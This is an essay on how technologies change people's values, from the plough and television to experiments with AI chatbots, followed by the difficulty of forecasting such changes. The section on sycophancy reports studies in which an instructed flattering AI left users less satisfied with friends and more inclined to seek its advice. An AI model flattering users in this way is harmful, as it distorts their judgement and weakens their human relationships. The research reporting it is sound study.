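*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, 2013) tested an idea from the economist Ester Boserup. Men and women who farm with hoes and digging sticks tend to share the work fairly evenly. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength and is harder to combine with looking after children, so in societies that adopted the plough, men did most of the farming and women did most of the work at home.

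The three economists used language to link records of how ethnic groups traditionally farmed to people living today. Where people's ancestors used the plough, fewer women now have paid jobs, own firms or sit in parliament, and people hold less equal views about women's roles. Hopster and colleagues explain that this holds after allowing for income, religion, family structure and inheritance rules, and also when Europe and countries such as the United States and Australia are left out. They describe the effects as relatively small but highly robust. Small effects are unsurprising, because so many other things influence the position of women.

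Societies that already kept women at home might have been more likely to adopt the plough, which would reverse cause and effect. To address this, Alesina and his colleagues looked at which crops the land suited. Ploughing helps more with some crops, such as wheat, than with others, so people whose land suits those crops have a reason to plough that is unrelated to their views on women. If their descendants also have less equal gender norms, the plough is a more likely cause than earlier prejudice. This method, called instrumental variable analysis, fails if the land affected gender norms in some other way, such as by making some regions richer.

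Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn also compared children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Such children can grow up under the same laws, have the same jobs open to them and never work on a farm, whether their ancestors used ploughs or hoes. The study found less equal beliefs about gender roles among those whose ancestors had used the plough.

This is hard to explain if tools change only options and beliefs. Those can explain why a farmer ploughed while his wife worked indoors, since that division of labour grew more food. But when the family moves to Chicago, that reason disappears, along with the family's skill with a plough, so a norm that was only a sensible response to the plough should disappear too. If Nina still holds it, her family has probably passed on the norm itself.

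A follower of Stigler and Becker has two good replies about work. Nina's parents may have taught her to run a house instead of preparing her for a career, which would make housework easier for her than for Clara. Or her relatives may make life unpleasant for women who take jobs, which would leave her with worse options than Clara. Neither reply explains why the relatives object to women taking jobs.

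The replies also explain opinions less well. One survey question in the study asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Someone who says yes is judging what people deserve, which doesn't follow from being good at housework. Another question asks whether men make better political leaders. Someone could say yes to that because of a false belief about ability, so the answer is weaker evidence about their values.

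The evidence shows that societies diverged, but without an earlier survey to compare with, it doesn't show that any society changed its values. Hopster and colleagues point out that nobody knows what gender norms were like before the plough. Early farmers may have descended from fairly equal hunter-gatherers, or from herders among whom women already had a low position.

Over time, other institutions came to sustain the norms that the plough had encouraged. Societies that used the plough were more likely to develop dowries, which the bride's family pays to the groom's. A daughter costs her parents money when she marries, so they have a reason to prefer sons even if they no longer farm. This may help explain how a norm can last so long, and why giving up a tool may not restore the values people had before it.

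### Television and laptops

Studies of more recent tools have what the plough case lacks, measurements from before the tool arrived. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) uses surveys of the same women in rural India over three years, during which cable television reached some of their villages. Compared with women elsewhere, women in those villages became less likely to find it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife or to prefer sons. They also reported more independence and had fewer children.

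Having cable doesn't make it easier to disapprove of wife-beating, so a change in viewers' options is unlikely to explain their new opinions. But programmes about city life might have taught viewers which answers an educated interviewer would like to hear. The fall in births helps address this concern because births are harder to fake than opinions.

The causal evidence is decent but disputed. Cable didn't reach villages at random, and it may have arrived first in places that were already changing. Jensen and Oster checked for this and argued that earlier trends didn't explain their results. *TV, Female Empowerment and Demographic Change in Rural India* (2014), a reanalysis by Vegard Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones, questioned how the original study had measured women's autonomy and how firmly the data supported its conclusions. Jensen and Oster defended their findings in a reply.

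Nina Hansen, Tom Postmes and colleagues measured values directly in *Information and Communication Technology and Cultural Change* (2012). A year after a development scheme gave laptops to Ethiopian children, the researchers compared 69 children using their laptops with 76 who had never had one and 24 whose laptops had broken. The users saw themselves as more independent and gave more weight to individualist values, but their traditional values, which put the group first, were no weaker.

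A child who has a laptop can do more things alone, but that wouldn't by itself make her think independence more important. The study is therefore better evidence of value change than a record of what the children did with their laptops. The children with broken laptops are a helpful comparison because the scheme had chosen them too, so the choice of children can't fully explain any difference between them and the users. But 24 is a small group, and children whose laptops break may differ from those whose laptops last. The children also seem to have added some values without giving any up, which fits poorly with the idea that new values must replace old ones.

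### Patterns, and the cases nobody writes up

Like Danaher and Sætra, Hopster and colleagues find in their own four cases that technology changes people's options and what they must give up to take them. They add that technology can unsettle an established norm or create conditions in which a norm lasts for centuries, and that both campaigners for a moral change and their opponents can use it.

One proposed example of an unsettled norm is duelling in Britain. Fighting with swords took training that few people outside the aristocracy had. Pistols took less skill, so businessmen and tradesmen could fight duels too. Once they did, a duel no longer marked a man out as a gentleman, and the custom lost its appeal. This explanation is plausible, but the historian Robert Shoemaker found that most London duellists were still gentlemen in the late eighteenth century. He thinks duelling declined because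 people came to expect gentlemen to be gentler and more self-controlled.

Meat is another of their cases. In a 2015 American survey, nearly a third of respondents said animals should have the same rights as people. Yet Europe and North America have produced more and more meat since the 1960s. Activists use cameras to expose suffering on farms, while industrial methods help keep it out of sight. Someone who looked only at what people buy would miss the change in their opinions, whereas the case of the pill can lead to the opposite mistake.

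These cases show how technology can contribute to moral change, but they can't show how often it does, because Hopster and colleagues chose cases in which technology already seemed to matter. They picked duelling because the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had called its decline a moral revolution, and the pill because scholars often discuss it as an example of moral change.

The historical cases can't show how often inventions change people's values, because scholars rarely write about inventions that didn't. Suppose 200 inventions spread widely in a century and ten of them changed people's values. If scholars write only about those ten, readers will find ten cases and no exceptions. Readers would find the same thing if all 200 had changed values but only ten had attracted attention. Studies with new data have a similar problem, because researchers tend to look where they expect an effect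 and journals tend to prefer papers that find one.

The historical record can also omit real changes. Few people would guess that their opinion of working women is connected to the historical use of the plough. Detecting that connection took data on hundreds of ethnic groups, and other slow changes may have gone unnoticed.

In a fairer study, researchers would choose the technologies before anyone knew the results. They might take every device that reached half the homes in a country between 1950 and 2000, and report the ones that changed nothing as fully as the others. But they would need to know what people valued before each device arrived, and for most devices nobody asked, because nobody knew which values the device might change.

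## Experiments with people who use AI systems

Researchers can still ask people what they want before they have used AI much, and ask them again later. They can also decide at random who talks to an AI and about what, which nobody could do with the pill or the plough. In recent experiments of this kind, people used an AI for five minutes to five weeks.

### Choosing an AI for next time

Shi and colleagues ran their short experiment twice, in autumn 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. Participants then exchanged text messages for five minutes with a randomly assigned partner. The final analysis covers 944 people.

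Afterwards, people who had talked to an AI were much more likely to choose one for next time, which looks as if a taste of AI wins people over. But the published counts also show what each group had asked for at the start, and they give a different picture:

| Partner in the conversation | Chose an AI beforehand | Chose an AI for next time | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
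| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Most of the gap comes from people who wanted AI less after talking to a human. The changes are approximate because the human option was "another participant" in the first question and "a human stranger" in the second. The experimenters also dropped more people from the human group, where partners sometimes quit. Still, talking to a stranger for a few minutes seems to have changed more people's minds than talking to an AI for a few minutes.

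Participants' beliefs help explain this. Those who asked for an AI had expected a stranger to be 1.93 points more judgemental on a seven-point scale. After talking to a human, participants rated humans 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected, though no more supportive. The conversation probably removed many participants' main reason for avoiding people.

People's existing preferences also affected how much they enjoyed the conversation. Only participants who had asked for an AI enjoyed talking to one more than talking to a human, by about one point out of seven. Shi and colleagues used a language model to score how empathetic the AI's messages were, and the scores were the same whether or not the person had wanted an AI. People who already prefer AI will therefore tend to enjoy it more, which gives them another reason to choose it.

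### A month of daily conversations

In the short experiments, people chose a partner for next time soon after the conversation. The 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI looked at such choices over a longer period. Each of the 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The experimenters randomly assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. At the start and end of the trial, participants ticked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could tick both a chatbot and a human.

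| Daily topic | Chose AI, first day to last | Chose a human, first day to last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% to 31.9% | 82.1% to 76.5% |

The trial had no group without AI, but the people with non-personal topics serve as a comparison. They used the same chatbot for just as long, and their choices hardly changed. The news, the passing of time and mere familiarity with ChatGPT are therefore unlikely to explain the shift in the personal group. The evidence is weaker for people who chose their own topics. They moved towards AI, but the share choosing a human did not fall significantly more than in the non-personal group.

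The shift was also modest. In the personal group, a net one in nine people switched to choosing AI, and nearly three-quarters still chose a human after confiding in AI every day for a month.

Many participants dropped out. Of the 2,539 who enrolled, fewer than two in five remained in the analysis after the researchers excluded those who missed daily tasks, skipped surveys or hardly used the chatbot, so the results describe people who were willing to keep going. Dropout may also have made the groups less alike. Before the first conversation, people in the personal group were already 11 points more likely to choose AI than people in the non-personal group, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Perhaps people who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives left the personal group early. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's first answer, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove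 it.

The trial used GPT-4o, so people might respond differently to newer models. Nobody checked whether participants later called their friends less.

The more often the AI validated a person's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end, even after adjusting for the topic and the person's first answer. But the experimenters didn't control how often the AI did this, so the validation may not have caused the choice. People who are already warming to an AI will tell it more about their troubles, which gives it more feelings to validate.

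### Better opinions or new wants

After five minutes with an AI, participants in the short experiments rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected and found it less judgemental. These results fit the view that tools change only options and beliefs, but they fit the rival view equally well if people came to like the AI for its own sake and therefore rated its support more highly. The month-long trial is even harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues report how people's choices changed but not how their beliefs did.

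People's opinions of an AI and their fondness for it also rise together over several days. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. With each session, participants rated the AI about 0.14 points higher on both competence and usefulness, and felt 0.15 points closer to it.

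Personalisation mattered less than the researchers had expected. Some participants had an AI that remembered their earlier conversations, some had one that knew their answers to a long survey, and the rest had one that knew nothing about them. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the AI, how comfortable they were asking it for advice, or how much they regretted what they had told it. It also didn't make them accept more of the AI's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. People whose AI remembered earlier conversations disclosed more personal details as the days went on, but they didn't report more intimate conversations than the others.

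Using the AI repeatedly therefore seems to have affected people more than the AI having information about them. But every group used an AI, so some of the rise could come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

To tell whether talking to an AI changes what people want or only improves their opinion of it, experimenters would have to improve that opinion without letting people talk to the AI. They could give one group a conversation and show another group a sample of other people's conversations, along with the ratings those people gave. Suppose both groups end up rating the AI's support at 5.5 out of 7, and 70% of each choose an AI for next time. The better opinion would then be enough to explain the choice. If the ratings were the same but 70% of the talkers and only 55% of the readers chose an AI, the conversation must have affected the choice beyond improving people's opinion.

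That could still be a matter of skill, since the talkers would have had some practice at confiding in an AI. The experimenters could rule that out by adding a choice that doesn't involve the AI, such as one between a blunt old friend and an agreeable new one.

### How people judge their friends

The closest thing to such evidence comes from experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users and flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to act either as a sycophantic AI, which supported whatever the user thought, or as a neutral AI, which laid out several points of view. They used a second step to remove any affirming language from the neutral AI's answers.

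In one of the studies, 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally take it to. They then discussed the problem with one of the two AIs. Those who got the sycophantic AI expected it to take more effort to make their friend, partner or relative understand. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

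The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral AI. They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 compared with 5.70.

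People with the sycophantic AI did not differ significantly from people with the neutral AI in how much time they spent with others, how well understood they felt by others, or how humble they were about their own opinions. If Ruth feels as well understood by Tom as ever but is less satisfied with an evening in his company, her expectations of an evening with a friend have most likely changed. She would then have a new standard for Tom, rather than for the AI.

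The difference in satisfaction could have other explanations. A sycophantic AI might tell Ruth that she was right in every quarrel, which could leave her cross with Tom and so less satisfied with him. Ibrahim and colleagues checked this in a separate study of 1,099 people, and found that one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more. Three weeks of such conversations might, though. The difference in satisfaction was also only a fifth of a point, on a measure the researchers had classed as exploratory before they began.

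Comparing a flattering AI with a neutral one measures the effect of flattery, but it doesn't measure the effect of using AI. The three-week study included people who used no AI, but they filled in only the first and last surveys, and the main results compare the AIs with one another.

When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that let users choose would therefore give many of them the version that made users find other people less satisfying.

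Moral opinions about chatbots may shift too. After five days, participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues found it more acceptable for people to seek care or friendship from a chatbot (each up by nearly half a point) and to tell it intimate things (up by 0.74 points). These judgements are about what anyone may do, so they are closer to values than a person's own choice of partner is. But the study had no comparison group that went without AI, so the researchers can't say how much of the change came from using it. Participants with a personalised AI ended up approving slightly less of seeking advice from chatbots than those whose AI knew nothing about them.

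Akbulut and colleagues also report that participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group whose AI had their survey answers. The evidence for this decline is weaker than it sounds, because the main text gives no before-and-after figures. It compares the groups at the end, adjusting for each person's starting level. The survey group was then 0.30 points more comfortable asking an expert than the group without personalisation, but the difference for asking a friend was not significant.

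### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Researchers can test for value change more directly with a questionnaire about values. For *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas. In one dilemma, a person had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. After writing each piece of advice, participants rated how much they resembled people with various goals, on a six-point scale.

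The researchers used Schwartz's theory of basic values to turn each person's ratings into a single score. The score is the person's average rating for personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus their average for social values, such as tradition and care for others. If Ruth averages 4.0 on the personal values and 4.4 on the social ones, her score is −0.4, roughly where participants started.

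Everyone wrote the first piece of advice alone. For the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The AI had instructions to act as a thinking partner, without promoting any values or recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text covering the considerations in the dilemma. Everyone then wrote the third piece alone.

People who had talked to an AI moved further towards personal values than the readers did, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. This was mostly because they valued goals such as success and influence more. Caring less about others explained little of the change, since unadjusted ratings for concern for others barely fell. How much people liked or trusted the AI did not predict how far they moved, and their value priorities did not become more alike.

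After one more task, which took about six minutes, the difference had almost disappeared. The remaining differences ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. About two-thirds of the decline came from the talkers' scores falling back, and the rest came from the readers' scores rising.

A conversation about a hard choice appears to briefly make success seem more important, which isn't value change if a value is a lasting standard. The conversations also took several minutes longer than reading did, so the extra time spent thinking may have caused some of the shift.

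A brief shift could still matter if people make their decisions while it lasts. Suppose Ruth talks to an AI before every big decision and decides as soon as the conversation ends. Her choices could lean towards ambition for years even if her values between conversations stayed the same. Whether this happens is unknown, because Rahman and colleagues did not score which way people's advice went.

### What faded and what lasted

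Of these researchers, only Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up with people long after an experiment had ended. Another team ran the experiment in summer 2024. They asked 89 people to use an AI for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, mostly to talk about feelings and relationships, while 60 others used AI as usual. The people with the daily task came to feel more attached to the AI. A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the 149 participants. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between the two groups in attitudes to AI, dependence on it, loneliness or connection with other people.

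| Study | Length of use | Last measurement | Result at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues, experiments | 5 minutes | Straight afterwards | More choose AI than after talking to a human |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Last day of use | AI seems closer and more useful |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | End of the three weeks | Flattered users less satisfied with other people |
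| Shi and colleagues, trial | 28 days | End of the trial | More choose AI, fewer choose a human |
| Rahman and colleagues | About 10 minutes | One task later | Shift nearly gone |
| Suh and colleagues | 5 weeks | One year later | No difference detected |

The shifts that seem to have lasted were measured in people who were still using the AI or had only just stopped. When researchers waited even a few minutes, they found little or no shift. But the studies measured different things, so they don't show that a preference for confiding in an AI would fade as quickly as a shift towards ambition.

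The year-long result is also less reassuring than it looks. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, researchers can usually detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the effects of flattery on satisfaction and advice-seeking were less than half that size. The planned comparisons did not include attachment, the measure that had risen in 2024. Everyone was also free to use AI during the year in between. If the people without a daily task gradually began confiding in AI too, the groups would end up alike even if nobody's preferences had returned to their starting point.

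Other experiments show that a short conversation can affect people for weeks. Rahman and colleagues cite one in which five minutes with a chatbot changed people's moral judgements for two weeks, and another in which a 30-minute exercise about particular values still had an effect four weeks later. In both cases the researchers set out to change people's minds. Deliberate influence may last longer than unintended influence, or unintended influence may need more than one conversation to have a lasting effect.

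Small lasting effects could add up over many conversations. Suppose that each conversation moves Ruth 0.4 points towards personal values and that 1% of the shift never fades. The remaining 0.004 points would be too small for any study of 200 people to detect. If she had such a conversation every day and the lasting effects accumulated, she would move by about 1.5 points in a year, more than three times the original shift. It is just as possible that the effects wouldn't accumulate, because people get used to things and their friends draw them back towards their earlier values. A study of one conversation can't show which would happen.

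The length of a shift also doesn't show whether a person's beliefs or values have changed. Ruth may believe for decades that an AI is a patient listener, simply because it is one, without any change in her values. A new standard might disappear within months if her friends laughed at it. It would be stronger evidence of a change in values if Ruth still found Tom's company lacking a year after she had given up the AI.

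All of these researchers recruited adults, many of them around 40. If Inglehart was right that people form their values mainly before adulthood, these participants were among the people least likely to change. A three-week trial with adults can't show how an AI affects someone who has confided in it since the age of twelve, and that effect could be quite different.

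## Why the changes are hard to foresee

A twelve-year-old who starts confiding in an AI today won't be able to tell researchers how it affected her as an adult until the 2030s. Developers are building that AI now, so they need to forecast how it will change what she wants. Such forecasts can fail for several unrelated reasons, and addressing one often doesn't help with the others.

### Predicting with today's tastes

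When Ruth first downloads the AI, the idea of confiding in it embarrasses her. She can imagine minding less after a few weeks, but not looking forward to it. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin call this projection bias in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They think people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much, so their predictions stay too close to their present tastes.

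They write the bias as a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

Utility here is how much a person gets from something. Her state is whatever her tastes depend on, such as how hungry she is or how used she is to a thing. If α is 0, she predicts her future tastes perfectly, and if α is 1, she assumes they won't change.

Suppose an evening with the AI is worth 2 out of 10 to Ruth now and will be worth 8 after a month, while an evening with Tom is worth 6 throughout. With α at 0.5, she predicts that an evening with the AI will be worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2, or 5. She expects to like it more than she does today but still prefer Tom. She would foresee preferring the AI only if α were below a third.

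Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested this kind of prediction by asking office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Some would get it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, and others just after lunch. Loewenstein and his co-authors give the share who chose an unhealthy snack:

| When choosing | Would be hungry next week | Would be full next week |
| --- | --- | --- |
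| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Hungry workers knew they would want less junk food after lunch, since far fewer of them chose it for that time. But 42% still chose it, compared with 26% of those who were full when they chose. If we treat the percentages as utilities, α is about 0.3 for the hungry workers and 0.4 for the full ones. This is a rough use of the formula, but the error is still large for hunger, a change of state that everyone has gone through thousands of times.

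People who don't own something also misjudge how much its owners value it. In one experiment, owners of a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. The people without mugs guessed that owners would ask $4.39, even though the experimenters paid them for accurate guesses. Someone who has never used an AI could similarly underestimate how much its users would mind losing it.

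People also make this error when predicting how major life changes will affect them. Healthy people in one study predicted that life on dialysis would score 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. The two groups may have read the scale differently, though another study found that a more precise scale made the gap bigger. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a study of people waiting for a kidney transplant, which compared their predictions with their own later ratings. A year later, those who had received a kidney rated their lives lower than they had predicted, and those still without one rated theirs higher.

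This bias can be partly corrected. Healthy people's predictions came closer to patients' reports when researchers got them to think harder about how people adapt. But that only helps if people know which way they will adapt. Loewenstein and his co-authors know of one possible exception, noise. People tend to expect to get used to it but often become more irritated. Ruth could make a similar mistake by assuming that the novelty of the AI would wear off.

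Projection bias can also lead people to take up things they will regret. Someone with only one chance to buy a product may overvalue or undervalue it. But someone who can buy it on any day, and can't easily reverse the purchase, will tend to buy on a day when she overvalues it. Ruth might ignore the AI on nine ordinary evenings and start using it on the tenth, when she is lonely and overestimates how lonely she will be in June. If using it becomes a habit, that will be harder to undo than the subscription, which she can cancel in a minute.

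### Ten years ahead

For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, what 30-year-olds predicted with what 40-year-olds remembered, since both were describing the decade between 30 and 40. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered.

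In a smaller study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a concert this week by the band they had loved ten years earlier.

People may exaggerate how much they have changed, which would make the predictions look worse than they are. For personality, the researchers checked this against a separate survey that had measured the same adults twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were close to what people remembered. The researchers had no such check for values.

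Asking people for a single best guess can also hide change that they expect. Suppose Ruth rates the importance of tradition at 4 out of 6, and thinks that in ten years it is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Her best single guess is 4. A researcher would record that she expects no change, even though she is certain that she will change and unsure only of the direction. This problem matters less for questions about whether someone will still have the same best friend or favourite food, and people underestimated change on those questions too. The illusion is probably real, but its size is uncertain, particularly for values.

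These people were all predicting ordinary life, which they had watched older people go through, rather than the effects of a new tool.

### Experiences nobody can describe beforehand

Even a person with no projection bias might be unable to put a value on something entirely new. In the philosopher L. A. Paul's best-known example, a woman has to decide by midnight whether to become a vampire. Her vampire friends love their new lives, but say she would have to become a vampire herself to understand. She can't be sure their advice is worth much, because the bite may have changed what they care about.

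As Paul explains in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), a transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and changes her core preferences. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. According to decision theory, a prospective parent should give each possible outcome a value and weigh it by its probability. If the value depends on what parenthood will be like for her, she cannot assign it beforehand.

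The main objection, which Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa make in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), is that she can estimate the number without knowing what the experience is like. They give the example of a mystery box, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in *Transformative Experience*. Everyone who looks into the box has a good experience that they can't describe, so it seems reasonable to look.

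Paul (2019) replies that even if a woman is told that motherhood will make her happier, she still won't know what being a mother will be like. Many people want to choose how to live based on what that life will be like. Paul also thinks that a person should judge the value of such an outcome for herself rather than rely on other people's ratings.

That reply is somewhat persuasive for someone choosing how to live, but it is a much weaker argument against forecasting. A developer can forecast without knowing what it is like to confide in an AI every night. She needs to know how many people will change and in what way, and she could learn that by surveying people who have already confided in one. But the mystery box example works only because other people have already looked inside the box.

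Even reports from people who have already been through a change can mislead. The philosopher Sarah Moss imagines that half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural doesn't know which figure applies to her. A developer who surveys the first users of an AI has the same difficulty, because she may not know which of their traits affected their answers.

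Other critics think people can use similar experiences to imagine a new one. A woman who helped to raise a much younger brother knows something about being a parent. Paul accepts this and says parenthood may therefore not be transformative for her. Ruth had kept a diary and sent thousands of text messages before she typed to an AI, so she had some basis for imagining what it would be like. She would have much less if the tool gave her a new sense.

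Paul's examples mostly involve a single decision, whereas tools tend to change people gradually, as love does. Smiling at someone or having dinner with them doesn't transform anybody, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but after decades together a person may have different priorities and see the world differently. Ruth decided thirty times to type for another evening, but she never had to decide whether to become someone who would rather confide in a machine, so nothing prompted her to ask what that would be like.

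### Uses nobody planned

A forecaster also has to guess what people will do with a tool, and the people who build it often guess wrong. The sociologist Claude Fischer found that American telephone companies spent decades selling the phone as a device for business and for running a household. Some company men considered chatting with friends a misuse of the line. The companies didn't seriously promote social calls until the 1920s, long after customers had started making them. Someone forecasting from the early advertisements would have predicted that the phone would have little effect on friendship.

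Swierstra says that new technologies typically arrive with inflated and incomplete promises. He also thinks that people worry about the wrong effects. He distinguishes hard impacts from soft ones. Hard impacts are measurable, nearly everyone agrees they are harmful, and they have an identifiable cause, such as an exploding reactor. Soft impacts are changes in people's relationships, norms and hopes. In 2013 he said that 99% of public attention to nanotechnology went to poisonous particles and environmental damage. The exact number is presumably rhetorical, but regulators have an understandable reason to prefer studying hard impacts, which are easier to measure and agree on.

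Tools also affect one another. Researchers spent years separating the effects of the pill from those of legal abortion, even though they had the full record. Someone forecasting the effects of 20 new tools has 190 pairs to consider, plus combinations of three or more.

Other people's behaviour makes prediction harder still. In the imaginary office where everyone ended up answering messages at night, replacing one person with someone slightly more stubborn prevented this. A forecaster would have needed to know when each colleague would give in.

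Good experimental evidence shows that social influence can make outcomes this unpredictable. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some people chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest were split into eight separate groups and could see how often members of their own group had downloaded each song. One song ranked 26th among the people who chose independently, but first in one group and 40th in another. The groups had the same songs and similar members, so their rankings differed mostly because of which songs happened to get early downloads. The outcomes were partly predictable, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. But for most songs, knowing what individuals liked wasn't enough to predict what a group would come to like.

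### Too early to know, too late to change

Developers often can't make up for poor prediction by releasing a tool, watching what happens and fixing any problems. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't yet know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, whose members thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

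In 2000, the ten people in Tom's office could have agreed over lunch not to send messages after six. By 2015, the firm had promised its clients a reply within two hours, and two colleagues had arranged their childcare around working in the evening. Adopting the same rule would then have meant renegotiating contracts and upsetting people who had done nothing wrong.

People facing Collingridge's dilemma at least learn eventually what went wrong. *Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2019) extends the dilemma to values, which makes it worse. When designers first decide what a technology should protect, they don't know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology may have changed the values people use to judge them. Suppose Tom's firm reviews its evening messages in 2015 by asking staff whether they are happy with them. Tom says yes, because he has come to think that considerate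 people reply. In 2000 he would have called the same situation a failure. The firm can't tell from the review whether the messages did no harm or the staff have stopped noticing the harm.

Some changes in values are also hard to foresee because they happen slowly. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede thought that a culture's values usually take 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens. Van de Poel cites studies that found faster change on Hofstede's own measures. But even a change that took 20 years would become visible only after most technologies were well established.

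Kudina and Verbeek recommend studying people when a technology first appears in public, because by then people have something definite to react to but haven't formed habits around it. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small screen and a camera, was at that stage in 2013, when Google started selling it to a limited group of early users. Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions about it and found people working out new meanings of privacy. For example, someone who thinks of privacy as keeping strangers out of her house and her letters has to think again when the man at the next table could be filming her with his glasses without her noticing.

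They describe the result as a modest form of anticipation, which seems right. Online discussions can reveal which questions a technology raises, but people who have only read about it may answer those questions differently once they have lived with it. No one could check the predictions that the discussions seemed to support, because Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in early 2015, before it was widely used.

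### What people say before they have seen it

Opinion polls about in vitro fertilisation (IVF) show how quickly such answers can go out of date. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought making babies this way was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England in July 1978. In a Gallup poll that summer, 60% of Americans favoured the procedure, and just over half said they would use it if they couldn't have a child any other way.

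A forecaster relying on the 1969 answers would have expected lasting opposition. Why people changed their minds is less clear. Many had feared that the babies would be deformed, and the birth of a healthy girl was good evidence that they need not be. Stigler and Becker could accept this, since it is a change in belief. But someone who thinks IVF is against God's will has no obvious reason to change her mind because the baby is healthy. The two polls also asked different questions nine years apart, so we can't tell from them how much of the shift the birth caused.

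Swierstra describes how some technology enthusiasts go much further, arguing that values always adapt to new technology in the end. They point out that people were at first appalled by vaccinations, trains and IVF, but they have chosen examples that fit. Gallup has asked Americans about human cloning since 2001, and large majorities have kept calling it morally wrong. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, though. Cloning may be an exception to the pattern, or opinion may change once a cloned child is born, as it did with IVF after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby.

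### Forecasts that have worked

The best-tested way to predict how one will react to something is to ask someone who has already experienced it. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested this by having women predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. They saw either his photograph and a profile he had written, or only the score a previous woman had given her own date with him. Seeing the score instead of the photograph and profile cut the average error by about half. Most of the women nevertheless thought the photograph and profile would be the better guide, so people may neglect this method even when it is available.

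Only 25 women made these predictions, although a second experiment, on how 88 students would feel about another student's judgement of them, pointed the same way. Both experiments were about feelings over a few minutes rather than changes in what someone values. For predicting longer changes, a better source would be people whose values researchers had measured before and after. Pettigrew similarly suggests that researchers could find out how often parents' preferences change and in which direction, and that a couple could use those frequencies when deciding whether to have a child. Parenthood is well suited to this because there are billions of parents to ask.

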